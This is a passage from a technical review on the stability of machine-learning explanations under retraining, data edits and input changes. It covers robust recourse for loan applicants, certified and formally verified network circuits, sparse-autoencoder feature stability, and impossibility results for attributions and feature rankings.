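APΔS required the smallest changes on every dataset, and the strict version of RobX required the largest. On HELOC, applicants would have to change their circumstances 2.6 times as much on average with RNCE as with APΔS, and the advice would survive in about 5 more cases out of 100. Some applicants would prefer to make the smaller changes and accept the greater risk that the advice fails. The strict version of RobX required changes 43% larger than the balanced version on HELOC, without a measurable gain in robustness. Larger changes alone don't make advice robust. On the wine data, the nearest-record baseline required larger changes than BetaRCE, but less of its advice survived.

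These survival rates count only advice that is valid for the current model, so a method could score 100% by advising one easy applicant and no one else. Kostrzewa and Zięba also report coverage, the share of applicants who receive any advice, and base validity, the share of that advice that leads to approval under the current model. Multiplying these three rates gives the share of all applicants who receive advice that works both before and after the update. By this measure, ROAR falls from 93.1% to 67.8% on the wine data because more than a quarter of its recommendations fail under the current model. APΔS falls from 58.5% to 53.1% on the breast cancer data because it ran out of time for 9.6% of cases.

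The benchmark has gaps that matter for lending. It tests only neural networks, because RNCE and APΔS require them, but many credit models are decision trees. It also doesn't account for features that people cannot change or the time they need to follow the advice.

### Sampling plausible retrained models

BetaRCE replaces the box of weights with a sample of models that the bank might train. In the benchmark, it used 32 bootstrap models and aimed for 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models would approve an applicant who follows the advice. If only 90% would, all 32 would still approve about 3.4% of the time. This is below the 5% error allowed, so unanimous approval is enough. The method needs only the models' outputs, so it also works for decision trees.

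BetaRCE's probability refers to models trained the same way as the sample. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, tested BetaRCE with a 90% target on networks trained on HELOC credit data. When they retrained on the original data plus some new records, the advice still led to approval under 93% of the new models on average. When they trained only on resamples of separate records, this fell to 79%. So even if the 90% is calculated correctly, a bank could see 79% if it updates its model in a way that the sample didn't represent.

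Their own method, CROCE, trains 40 bootstrap models and averages their approval probabilities for each training record. It then trains a generative model to learn where records with a given average lie, and searches for advice close to the applicant's current record in a region where the average is at least γ. The bank can change γ without retraining anything. On HELOC networks, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the share of advice that survived the harder test from 93% to 98%, but the average size of the recommended change grew by almost half.

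Kostrzewa and colleagues describe γ as the minimum fraction of models that should agree, but an average probability doesn't guarantee that level of agreement. If 17 of 40 models assign approval a probability of 1 and the other 23 assign it 0.49, the average is above 0.7 although most of the models predict refusal. CROCE has no formal guarantee, and Kostrzewa and colleagues warn that its robustness may fail if the real update falls outside the variation in the ensemble.

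They also found that RobX did much worse with a lower stability threshold than in the eight-change benchmark. On HELOC, following its advice led to approval by only 79% of neural networks and 43% of logistic models in the harder test. RobX's near-perfect results in the benchmark therefore depend on its settings, and perhaps on the type of model.

A Bayesian approach replaces the ensemble with a posterior, a probability distribution that says how plausible each setting of the weights is given the data. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, look for advice that has a high average probability of approval under the posterior and varies little between settings. If that average is p before an update, they prove that afterwards it is at least

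p − 2√(K/2),

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new posterior is from the old one. Advice that starts at 95% stays above 50% as long as K is below about 0.101. The bound is looser than it needs to be. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the same argument works without the factor of 2, which would allow K to reach about 0.405.

The larger problem is that nobody knows K until the bank has retrained. In Duell and Fan's main test, on breast cancer data, K stayed below 0.0005 and the bound held at around 0.97. But they added 1% of the data at a time, updated only the final layer and used a very low learning rate. They say the learning rate has to be small for the bound to be meaningful, so the guarantee suits minor fine-tuning better than full retraining.

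An average over a posterior can also hide a plausible model that refuses. *AVCG* (2026) distinguishes such averages from robustness across all near-equivalent models, meaning those that fit the data about equally well. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, certify the second kind without sampling. They approximate the near-equivalent models by an ellipsoid around the current weights θ. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x′ is

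θ·x′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′),

where ε is the permitted increase in training loss and H describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move. If H is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, and ε is 0.02, one unit of the first feature can lose 0.02 of its contribution to the score, while one unit of the second can lose 0.2. The method therefore favours changes to features whose effect the data have pinned down. A box treats both weights alike.

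For logistic models, the ellipsoid only approximates the true set of near-equivalent models. For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues vary only the final layer, which leaves out the new initialisations and architectures that degraded APΔS the most.

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) starts from a finite list of competing models, which may include both trees and neural networks, and looks for the best worst-case advice within a fixed budget. Sometimes no advice works for every model, as when one approves only people with more than three credit cards and another only people with fewer than three. The bank could then tell the applicant so, or give advice for the model it is most likely to use.

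### When the cut-off moves

Advice can also fail without any change to the model. Suppose a lender can fund two loans and four people apply, with scores of 90, 80, 70 and 60. The lender funds the first two and tells the others they would have needed 80. Both reach 80 and apply again, but a new applicant arrives with 85. Only one of the two can now get a loan, although both followed the advice and the model still gives them both 80. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives a similar example. Checking the advice against more models cannot rule out this failure, because it depends on what the other applicants do.

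In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) therefore chooses who receives advice and what score each person should aim for, accounting for how these choices will move the cut-off. In experiments, individual targets allowed more of the advice to hold but required more effort from those who followed it. When the lender accepted low or medium reliability, a common target generally offered the better trade-off.

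## Certifying explanations of a network's internal circuits

Attributions, sufficient feature sets and counterfactual advice explain a decision through its input, while a circuit explains it through the network's internal parts. As with the crocodile pictures in the opening section, the circuit researchers find depends on the examples they use.

### How examples determine a circuit

One standard task for language models is to complete a sentence such as "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to". The right answer is Jessica. To find the circuit behind this behaviour, researchers pair each sentence with a corrupted version that has other names. They run the model on the original sentence, but give one internal connection, or edge, the value it has on the corrupted one, and record how far Jessica's score falls relative to Rachel's. They repeat this for every edge and sentence,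 average each edge's effects, and keep the edges with the largest averages. Measuring every edge takes a long time, so most software estimates the effects from gradients.

An edge can matter a lot for some sentences and little for others. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 and an edge has effects of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on five sentences. Its average is 0.52, so it joins the circuit. Replacing the first sentence with one where the effect is 0.2 lowers the average to 0.38, and the edge drops out.

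Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's effect varies across inputs in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of the exact effect was about half its mean. When they estimated the effect with gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original examples with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them each time, and searched for a circuit using each dataset. The overlap between two circuits, meaning the edges in both divided by the edges in either, averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two 100-edge circuits with that overlap share about 72 edges. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.80, although this average omits one task. Circuits in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model, were less stable than those in GPT-2 Small.

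The researcher's choice of settings can matter more than the data. In one case, Méloux and colleagues changed how the software averaged the effects and what it substituted for each edge's value. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of examples. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

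### Voting on random subsets

*Certified Circuits* bases a proof on this kind of resampling. Anani and colleagues delete each example with probability p, run an existing discovery method on the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each run includes or excludes each component, which can be a neuron or an edge. A component is certified as part of the circuit if the share of runs that include it is provably above a threshold τ, and certified as outside the circuit if the share that exclude it is provably above τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

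As with added noise, the size of the majority limits what an edit can do. Suppose someone replaces one example. The replacement can affect a run only if the random deletion spares it, so a component's share of the votes changes by at most 1 − p. For r edits, a share p^r of the runs contain none of the edited examples, and the votes change by at most 1 − p^r. A component that starts with a share above τ therefore keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

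r = floor( log(1.5 − τ) / log p ).

For images, Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. The formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, which rounds down to one edit. One edit can reduce a 95% share to 55%, still a majority, but two could reduce it to 31%.

As with their pixel certificates, the proof shows only that each certified component keeps its majority, so the circuit can still change within the radius. Suppose the discovery method includes a neuron unless a certain picture is in the dataset. Without that picture, the neuron wins every vote. Adding it is a single edit that puts the picture in 40% of the subsets, so the neuron's share falls to 60%. The method then abstains, and the neuron leaves the circuit. An edit could also bring in a neuron that previously had a 94% share. The proof does rule out a single edit moving a neuron from certified in to certified out.

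The radii for GPT-2 Small are much larger. With p = 0.99, they reach 42 on a harder version of the names task and 50 on a task about years, in which the model has to give the end year of a war that began in 1799. Sampling 100 prompts with replacement changes about 37 of them, so these radii would cover most such resamples. For the ordinary names task, where p is 0.95, the radius is only 9.

Each task has only 100 prompts for discovery. When each prompt is deleted with probability p = 0.99, the average subset contains one prompt, and 37% of subsets contain none. If empty subsets counted as votes against an edge, no edge could win more than 63% of the vote, so the software must treat them differently. The proof would cover returning a fixed default answer for an empty subset, but it would not directly cover drawing a new subset, because redrawing changes the deletion probabilities.

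The 1,000 runs add little computing time for image models, because the software can score each picture once and reuse the score in every subset. Certifying one class on ResNet-101, a standard image network, took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary run.

### Smaller circuits with higher scores

Anani and colleagues looked for circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 pictures per class. They then switched off every neuron outside the circuit and measured how often the remaining network gave the right class. The table shows the best accuracy on ResNet-101 and the share of neurons needed to reach it.

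| Test pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Share of neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.34 |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.40 → 0.27 |
| ImageNet-C, blurred | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.70 → 0.42 |
| ImageNet-O, objects from outside ImageNet's classes | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.70 → 0.42 |

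On GPT-2 Small, both kinds of circuit answered every ordinary prompt correctly, but the certified ones used 38% to 75% fewer edges. For the task about years, the share of edges fell from 4% to 1%. On the harder names task with distracting clauses added, accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.91 with about the same number of edges. These comparisons favour certification somewhat, because they use the best of nine combinations of p and τ for each task.

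A larger problem with the image results is that the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. This is another form of the explanation that never changes. Such a bias would help explain how removing neurons raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 7% to 94%. The ImageNet-O result is even more suspicious because its pictures show objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, so a score of 0.98 cannot mean that the circuits classified them correctly. Testing each circuit on pictures of other classes would show how much of the gain comes from bias. The first row also reuses the pictures the researchers used to find the circuits.

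Certification seems to help beyond averaging, since a simple majority vote over the same subsets scored lower on all five datasets. But the gain depends on the discovery method and the network. With two other ways of ranking neurons, accuracy on ImageNet rose by only one or two percentage points, and on a vision transformer the best accuracies differed by at most about two points.

For digital watches, the neurons on which the method abstained mostly responded to hands and wrists, while the certified neurons responded to watch faces. This is encouraging, but the vote can remove a misleading cue only if the cue's importance varies between subsets. If every picture showed a watch on a wrist, wrist neurons could win every vote, and the method would certify them.

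### Verifying a circuit over a range of inputs

A circuit can survive edits to the dataset and still behave differently from the full network on a slightly altered picture. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule this out for small networks. They call a circuit input-robust if

‖ f_C(z) − f_G(z) ‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a range Z,

where f_G is the full network and f_C is the circuit, with everything outside it fixed at a constant such as zero.

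To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network that takes one input and returns both outputs. A verifier then tries to prove that the outputs never differ by more than δ. To find a circuit, they remove components one at a time, just as the standard algorithm for sufficient feature sets frees features.

Each circuit in the experiments covers three images and a small box around each. For digit images, each pixel's value can change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison method runs the same search but checks agreement only on the three images themselves.

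| Network | Components | Size when checked on samples | Share that hold over the whole range | Size when verified | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

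All the verified circuits hold over the whole range, and on average they need at most about three more components than circuits found by checking samples. Checking samples took less than a third of a second, but most of the resulting circuits failed somewhere in the range. The guarantee for digits allows the correct class's raw score to differ by up to 2, so the circuit could still predict another digit. Under a stricter version, which required the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, verified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

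Fixing the rest of the network at zero is also somewhat arbitrary, because those components may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a patching-robust circuit as one whose output stays within δ of the network's when the other components take the values they have on any input in Z. Circuits found by fixing the other components at zero or at their average values passed this test in 33% to 63% of cases. Verified circuits always passed and were about the same size.

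Removing components one at a time doesn't always give a minimal circuit. Suppose a network computes A + B − C, and B and C are always equal. A alone reproduces the output. But if the search starts with all three, removing only B or only C changes the output, so the search keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching range includes the input range, and any mixture of component values from different inputs can also arise from a single input. The last condition is strict. This example violates it because taking B from one input and C from another can make them differ, which no single input can do.

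### What happens when the input, data or model changes

Only the guarantee of Hadad and colleagues applies when an input changes. It shows that the circuit still tracks the network, provided the input stays within the verified range. Their search could find a different circuit if it used another three images, although the old circuit would remain valid for its own range. Only the guarantee of Anani and colleagues applies when the dataset changes.

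Neither guarantee covers a changed model. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so both the votes and the verified bounds may become wrong. A laboratory could certify the new model, but two separate certificates don't bound how much the circuit changed from one model to the other.

Both methods have also been tested only on models much smaller than the largest current ones. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and Hadad and colleagues say that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. The deletion vote scales much better because it treats the discovery method as a black box. But the largest language model Anani and colleagues tested it on was GPT-2 Small, and they describe larger ones as an open question. If circuits in larger models vary more, as those in Llama did, the vote may abstain on more of their edges.

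### Internal features and written explanations

Many researchers now build circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. An autoencoder's features depend on the random seed used to start its training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none.

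The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them had little effect, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they were active. Together, they covered much the same region of the network's internal space in every run, which suggests that the autoencoders often divide the same region into different features. It might therefore be possible to certify the whole region even where certifying each feature would fail.

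Stability also depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder uses at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder used 64 at a time. The share was 56% with 128 and close to zero with 256. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good performance doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

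An explanation can also depend on the training data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a feature for refusing requests that was found using chat data but failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They argue that interpretability claims need to be reproducible before anyone uses them to evaluate a model.

Training repeatedly with different random seeds may be almost as useful as proving that a feature is stable across seeds. If a feature reappears in all 95 other runs, we can be 95% confident that it would reappear in at least 97% of future runs. The feature could still fail to appear for some seeds, but this is usually acceptable because seeds are normally chosen at random, not by an attacker. The exception is a developer who trains several autoencoders and publishes the most flattering one.

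Researchers often have a language model write a short description of each feature. A plausible description is weak evidence of stability, since earlier work obtained such descriptions even for networks with random weights. The wording can still help indicate whether a feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 39% of descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings (fragments of text), compared with 11% for stable features. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

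A model can also write its own reasons for a decision. Certifying these would require a measure of distance between texts, which is hard to define because adding "not" can reverse a text's meaning, while two texts can give the same reason in different words. A bank could instead assign each text a reason from a fixed list, such as low income or short credit history, and certify the reason that wins a vote. The certificate would cover only the category, and the model might still have decided for some other reason.

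### How much robustness to demand

Requiring an explanation to be more robust can make it less informative, because the circuit may grow to include almost the entire network. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel value in an image of a digit change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average verified circuit grew from 16 of the network's 31 neurons to 29.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* when they split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts. About 10,000 parts were in use overall, but on average only 205 mattered at each position in a text. By their standard, removing any combination of the unimportant parts, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged.

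A weaker standard, which only requires the output to stay the same when all the unimportant parts are removed together, would allow useless explanations. Someone could invent a separate part for every input, design it to reproduce the model's output on that input, and call it unimportant for all other inputs. Removing all the unimportant parts would then always give the right output, but the explanation would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. This explanation fails the strict standard because leaving in a few parts made for other inputs would disrupt the output.

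But the strict standard can also reject sensible decompositions. A network may contain thousands of small circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each adding or subtracting 0.001 at random, so that their total is typically about 0.1. An adversary who removes every circuit that subtracts leaves about 5,000 that add, for a total of about 5. This changes the output a great deal, even though no inactive circuit was doing anything important.

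Bushnaq and colleagues therefore made the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it had to find systematic flaws instead of exploiting the noise on one input. Their decomposition still failed when the search ran longer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered outputs rose from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They think decompositions can be made much more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

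They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model. For example, a developer who removes the parts involved in biology wants the model's behaviour on other subjects to stay the same, and is unlikely to choose a combination of parts tuned to the noise in one sentence. This seems reasonable when the person choosing the removals wants to understand the model. It's riskier when a developer uses the decomposition to persuade an auditor that the model is safe, because the developer can choose tests that the decomposition passes. The auditor would need to specify the permitted removals in advance, and nobody can issue a certificate until those removals are specified.

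## Proofs that stability can conflict with usefulness and faithfulness

Tighter bounds and faster verifiers would improve most of the certificates so far, but some guarantees are impossible with any method. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both point people towards a better decision and change gradually as the input changes.

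### Why the advice has to jump

Fokkema and colleagues read an attribution as a direction to move in. A positive score means the person should raise that feature, and a negative score means they should lower it. Each person can move at most a distance δ and wants a certain gain, such as raising the model's output by τ. If any change within that distance would achieve the gain, the attribution must point towards one that does. This requirement is lenient because any successful direction will do, the size of the scores doesn't matter, and the attribution can be anything for people who have no way to succeed. The stability requirement is only that the attribution be continuous, so it can't jump between inputs that are arbitrarily close together.

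A model with one feature is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the output is f(x) = x², a person can change x by at most 1, and she needs the output to rise by at least 0.5. Moving left by 1 changes the output by

(x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x,

which is at least 0.5 when x is 0.25 or less. Moving right by 1 changes it by 1 + 2x, which is at least 0.5 when x is −0.25 or more. Shorter steps never succeed where the full step fails, so these are all the options, and everyone has at least one.

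The score must be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. If the score is continuous, it must therefore equal zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. At that point it indicates neither direction, although both would succeed. The full theorem extends the argument to many features and to any goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, apart from trivial cases.

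SmoothGrad gives this model a score of 2x, which is continuous and fails only at x = 0. Integrated gradients can fail for many more inputs. In another of the paper's examples, the output is e^(−x²), the reference input is zero, and people want to divide the output by at least 1.65 (the square root of e), so the same moves succeed as before. But the score is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at zero, so it points the wrong way for everyone with x above 0.25. The negative score correctly shows that the output is lower than at the reference, but it is a mistake to treat it as advice on which way to move.

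A more practical example came from van Erven's failed attempts to upload a photo for a Dutch railway card. The researchers imagined a website that accepts a photo if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. If the two are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help. But the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score, suggesting that the user should brighten the whole photo equally, which would leave the contrast unchanged.

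A failure at a single point is harmless for some certificates. In the x² model, suppose the score is x, except at x = 0, where it is 0.001. The score then always points towards a successful move, and an edit changes it by at most the edit's length plus 0.001. A certificate that tolerates score changes of up to 0.01 could cover the edit from −0.001 to 0.001, even though that edit reverses the advice. If the explanation gives only the direction, −1 or 1, the same edit changes it by 2, so no certificate with a threshold below 2 can cover the edit. The theorem therefore matters most for certificates about the direction of the advice, which is what people act on.

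The same conflict can arise in lending. Suppose a bank approves anyone who earns at least $50,000 or owes at most $10,000. An applicant earns $45,000 and owes $15,000, and she can change her finances by at most $6,000, measured as straight-line distance. She could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by paying off $5,000 of debt. If she splits her effort evenly, each figure improves by only about $4,200 and the bank refuses her again. Applicants with slightly different finances may have only one of the two options. Advice that changed gradually from "earn more" to "pay off debt" would have to give some people in between a combination that fails.

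### When the advice can change gradually

The conflict would disappear if the bank required both conditions instead of either one. The accepted applications would then form a convex set, so a straight line between any two of them would pass only through accepted applications. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for such a set, advice to move to the nearest accepted application is continuous and always points towards approval if approval is within reach. The proof assumes that people can change every feature freely.

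Convexity also certifies stability without any computation. A standard result in geometry is that when a point moves, the nearest point in a convex set moves no further. So if an applicant corrects her income by $200, the finances that the bank recommends can shift by at most $200. Linear models have convex sets of accepted applications, but decision trees and neural networks often don't.

For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for when an explanation can be both stable and useful, assuming nobody is satisfied at the start. It must be possible to split everyone who has an option into two groups that don't touch, one that can succeed by moving left and one that can succeed by moving right. The score can then pass through zero among people who have no options. The condition fails for x² because everyone has an option and neither direction works for everybody, so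 both groups contain people and they must touch. A similar condition covers several features if each person can change only one of them.

Counterfactual advice jumps only where two or more accepted applications tie for nearest, and in ordinary classification the set of such points has zero volume. But a small edit can greatly change the advice for anyone close to one of these points, which in extreme cases could be every applicant.

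### Offering every option

Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning every direction that succeeds, because the conflict comes from having to choose one. With the x² model, people with x between −0.25 and 0.25 would learn that they can move in either direction, and a small change to x at zero would no longer reverse the advice.

A set of options can still change abruptly. At x = 0.25, moving left to −0.75 is just enough, but at x = 0.26 no move to the left works. The set changes by about 1.5, measured by the greatest distance from an option in one set to the nearest option in the other. A certificate using that distance would fail, even though the lost option no longer works and the advice to move right remains valid. A more suitable certificate would prove that at least one listed option still works after the change, or list only options that do. The paper offers sets as a preliminary idea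 and doesn't develop such a certificate.

Another option is to explain the decision with a more abstract feature. Increasing the contrast is right for every rejected photo, so the website could tell people to do that and let them decide whether to darken or lighten the background. This works when the model is linear in the abstract feature, but someone has to find that feature and make sure people know how to change it.

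When the conflict can't be avoided, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse before stability. This seems right for a refused applicant, since stable advice doesn't help her if it leads her in the wrong direction.

### Rankings that reverse after retraining

Retraining creates a similar conflict for rankings of features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties:

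- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution gives that feature a higher score.
- It is stable if the same ranking serves every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of a verifier.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. In the earlier example, a table records income in two identical columns, here called x₁ and x₂. One training run produces the model 2x₁ and another produces 2x₂. An attribution based on the column each model uses ranks x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second. A complete ranking must place one column above the other. If it is also stable, that order is the same for both models, so it is unfaithful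 to one of them.

The proof does not depend on correlation, which only gives a reason to expect that models with opposite orders exist. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since a ranking that is the same for every model cannot match two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple, but their claims about how often the disagreement arises need further assumptions.

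If two features are interchangeable in the data, and the type of model allows swapping them, then every model that scores them unequally has an equally accurate counterpart with the scores swapped. If training is also random and treats the two features alike, each feature ranks above the other half the time. That result requires exact ties to have zero probability, and the researchers describe their argument for this as informal.

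The analysis of gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, relies on an assumed formula for how often the trees use each feature. The conclusion is that the dominant feature in a pair with correlation ρ gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's score, or about 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In experiments, the trees used the dominant feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on their depth.

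Caraker and colleagues checked the core theorem and most of the later ones in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The check confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't establish that boosting software satisfies those assumptions. The measured ratios suggest that the formula is a rough guide at best.

### How often the order changes

According to the paper's abstract, ranking a correlated pair "reduces to a coin flip", but in its experiments this happened only when the features were also about equally important. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast cancer data with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. Two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places at a rate of 48% (the maximum is 50%). Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but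 clearly different importance, swapped at a rate of only 2%. In data from Lending Club, a loan company, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

Instability also depends on the source of randomness. Without random sampling of rows or columns, XGBoost gave the same ranking for every random seed. Using one fixed test set for all 50 breast cancer models, instead of a different one for each, reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102, out of 435.

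To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. At least one unstable pair appeared in 52 datasets (68%), including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

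The 68% is the share of datasets, not explanations, with at least one unstable pair, even if that pair ranks near the bottom of a long list. Caraker and colleagues think the figure is probably too low because 20 models may miss some unstable pairs. They put the chance of detecting one at 60% in one passage and 32% in another. But the figure could also be too high. If each model has a 5% chance of reversing a pair, there is about an 8% chance that at least three of the 20 will do so, which is enough for the pair to count as unstable. In a dataset with 20 independent pairs like this, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%.

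### Averaging and reporting ties

The proposed remedy, called DASH, is to give up completeness. The bank trains at least 25 models with different random seeds, computes the importance scores for each one, and averages them. A pair counts as tied if

(average gap between the two scores) / (s/√M) < 1.96 in absolute value,

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the gap between them. If the average gap is 0.02, s is 0.1 and M is 25, the result is 1, so the bank reports a tie.

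The ranking has to allow ties because averaging cannot settle the order of two interchangeable features. Their expected gap is zero, so however many models the bank trains, the small gap left in the average is equally likely to favour either feature. If one feature is slightly more important, averaging over enough models does find the right order. To get the order wrong at most 5% of the time, the bank needs about 2.71s²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true gap.

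For the breast cancer pair that swapped most often, this comes to about 120 models. Averages of 25 models still reversed the pair at a rate of 29.8%, compared with 44.8% for single models. The researchers had only 50 models, so every average of 50 was identical and the reported reversal rate was zero. Their approximation predicts a rate of about 14% for averages of 50.

On artificial data, averaging 25 models cut the reversal rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. A method that did not rank two features when their confidence intervals overlapped had a reversal rate of 0.2–3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs. As with smoothing methods that abstain, a low reversal rate means little unless the bank also reports how many pairs it ranked.

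Ties can also be unstable, since a pair of features close to the 1.96 cut-off can be tied in one batch of models and ranked in the next. This is milder than a reversal, but the explanation still changes. The test can also find income tied with debt, and debt tied with credit history, while ranking income above credit history, so the bank can't sort the features into separate groups of tied features. If the bank trains too few models, features that really differ in importance may come out as tied.

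A bank can sometimes remove the cause by deleting a duplicate column before training, which loses no information. Deleting a column that is merely correlated with another may make the model less accurate.

### Does the average explain the deployed model?

DASH changes the explanation but not the deployed model. If the bank uses the model 2x₁, averaging over many training runs will give x₁ and x₂ equal importance, although the deployed model does not use x₂. If the two columns come from separate credit bureaus and the applicant finds an error in the second, correcting it cannot affect the bank's decision, even though the two columns have equal importance in the explanation.

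Caraker and colleagues assign ties zero unfaithfulness because a tie doesn't put either feature first. By that definition the average is faithful, but it still misleads the applicant about the model that refused her. They distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models tends to learn, and their aim is to explain the class. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend showing both the average and the model's own scores, with a warning that those scores are unstable.

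The bank could also deploy the average of the models. Lin and colleagues point out that averaging the attributions of several models is sometimes the same as computing the attribution of the averaged model. This holds for Shapley values if the method fills in missing features the same way for every model. The average of 2x₁ and 2x₂ is x₁ + x₂, which does use both columns equally.

DASH drops the signs of the scores before averaging them, so its scores wouldn't exactly match the averaged model. If a feature scores +1 for an applicant in one model and −1 in another, its effects cancel in the averaged model, but DASH still gives it a score of 1. A bank that deploys the averaged model should therefore average the signed scores. The explanation would then describe the system that made the decision, but each decision would take 25 model runs, and the next batch of models would give a slightly different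 average.

### Small changes that reverse a ranking

The impossibility result is compatible with the theorem of Lin and colleagues that two models with similar predictions on realistic data get similar attributions under conditional removal, because scores can stay close while their order changes. Suppose an applicant has a value of 1 in both columns, and the columns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Shapley values depend on how the method removes a feature.

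| How the method removes a feature | Scores for 2x₁ | Scores for 2x₂ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2.83 |
| Infers it from the other column, correlation 0.99 | (1.01, 0.99) | (0.99, 1.01) | 0.03 |
| Infers it from the other column, identical columns | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Setting missing features to zero makes the two explanations very different, as it did for the matching income columns earlier. With conditional removal and nearly identical columns, the top feature still changes, but each score changes by only 0.02. With identical columns, no reversal occurs, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to that pair.

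Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional removal does not avoid the impossibility when two features have equal effects and play the same causal role. This is true of the order in which the features are ranked, provided some model scores them unequally, but the table shows that a reversal can involve only a small change. Their experiments don't establish how often such reversals happen because the SHAP software setting they used, as they acknowledge, doesn't implement conditional removal exactly.

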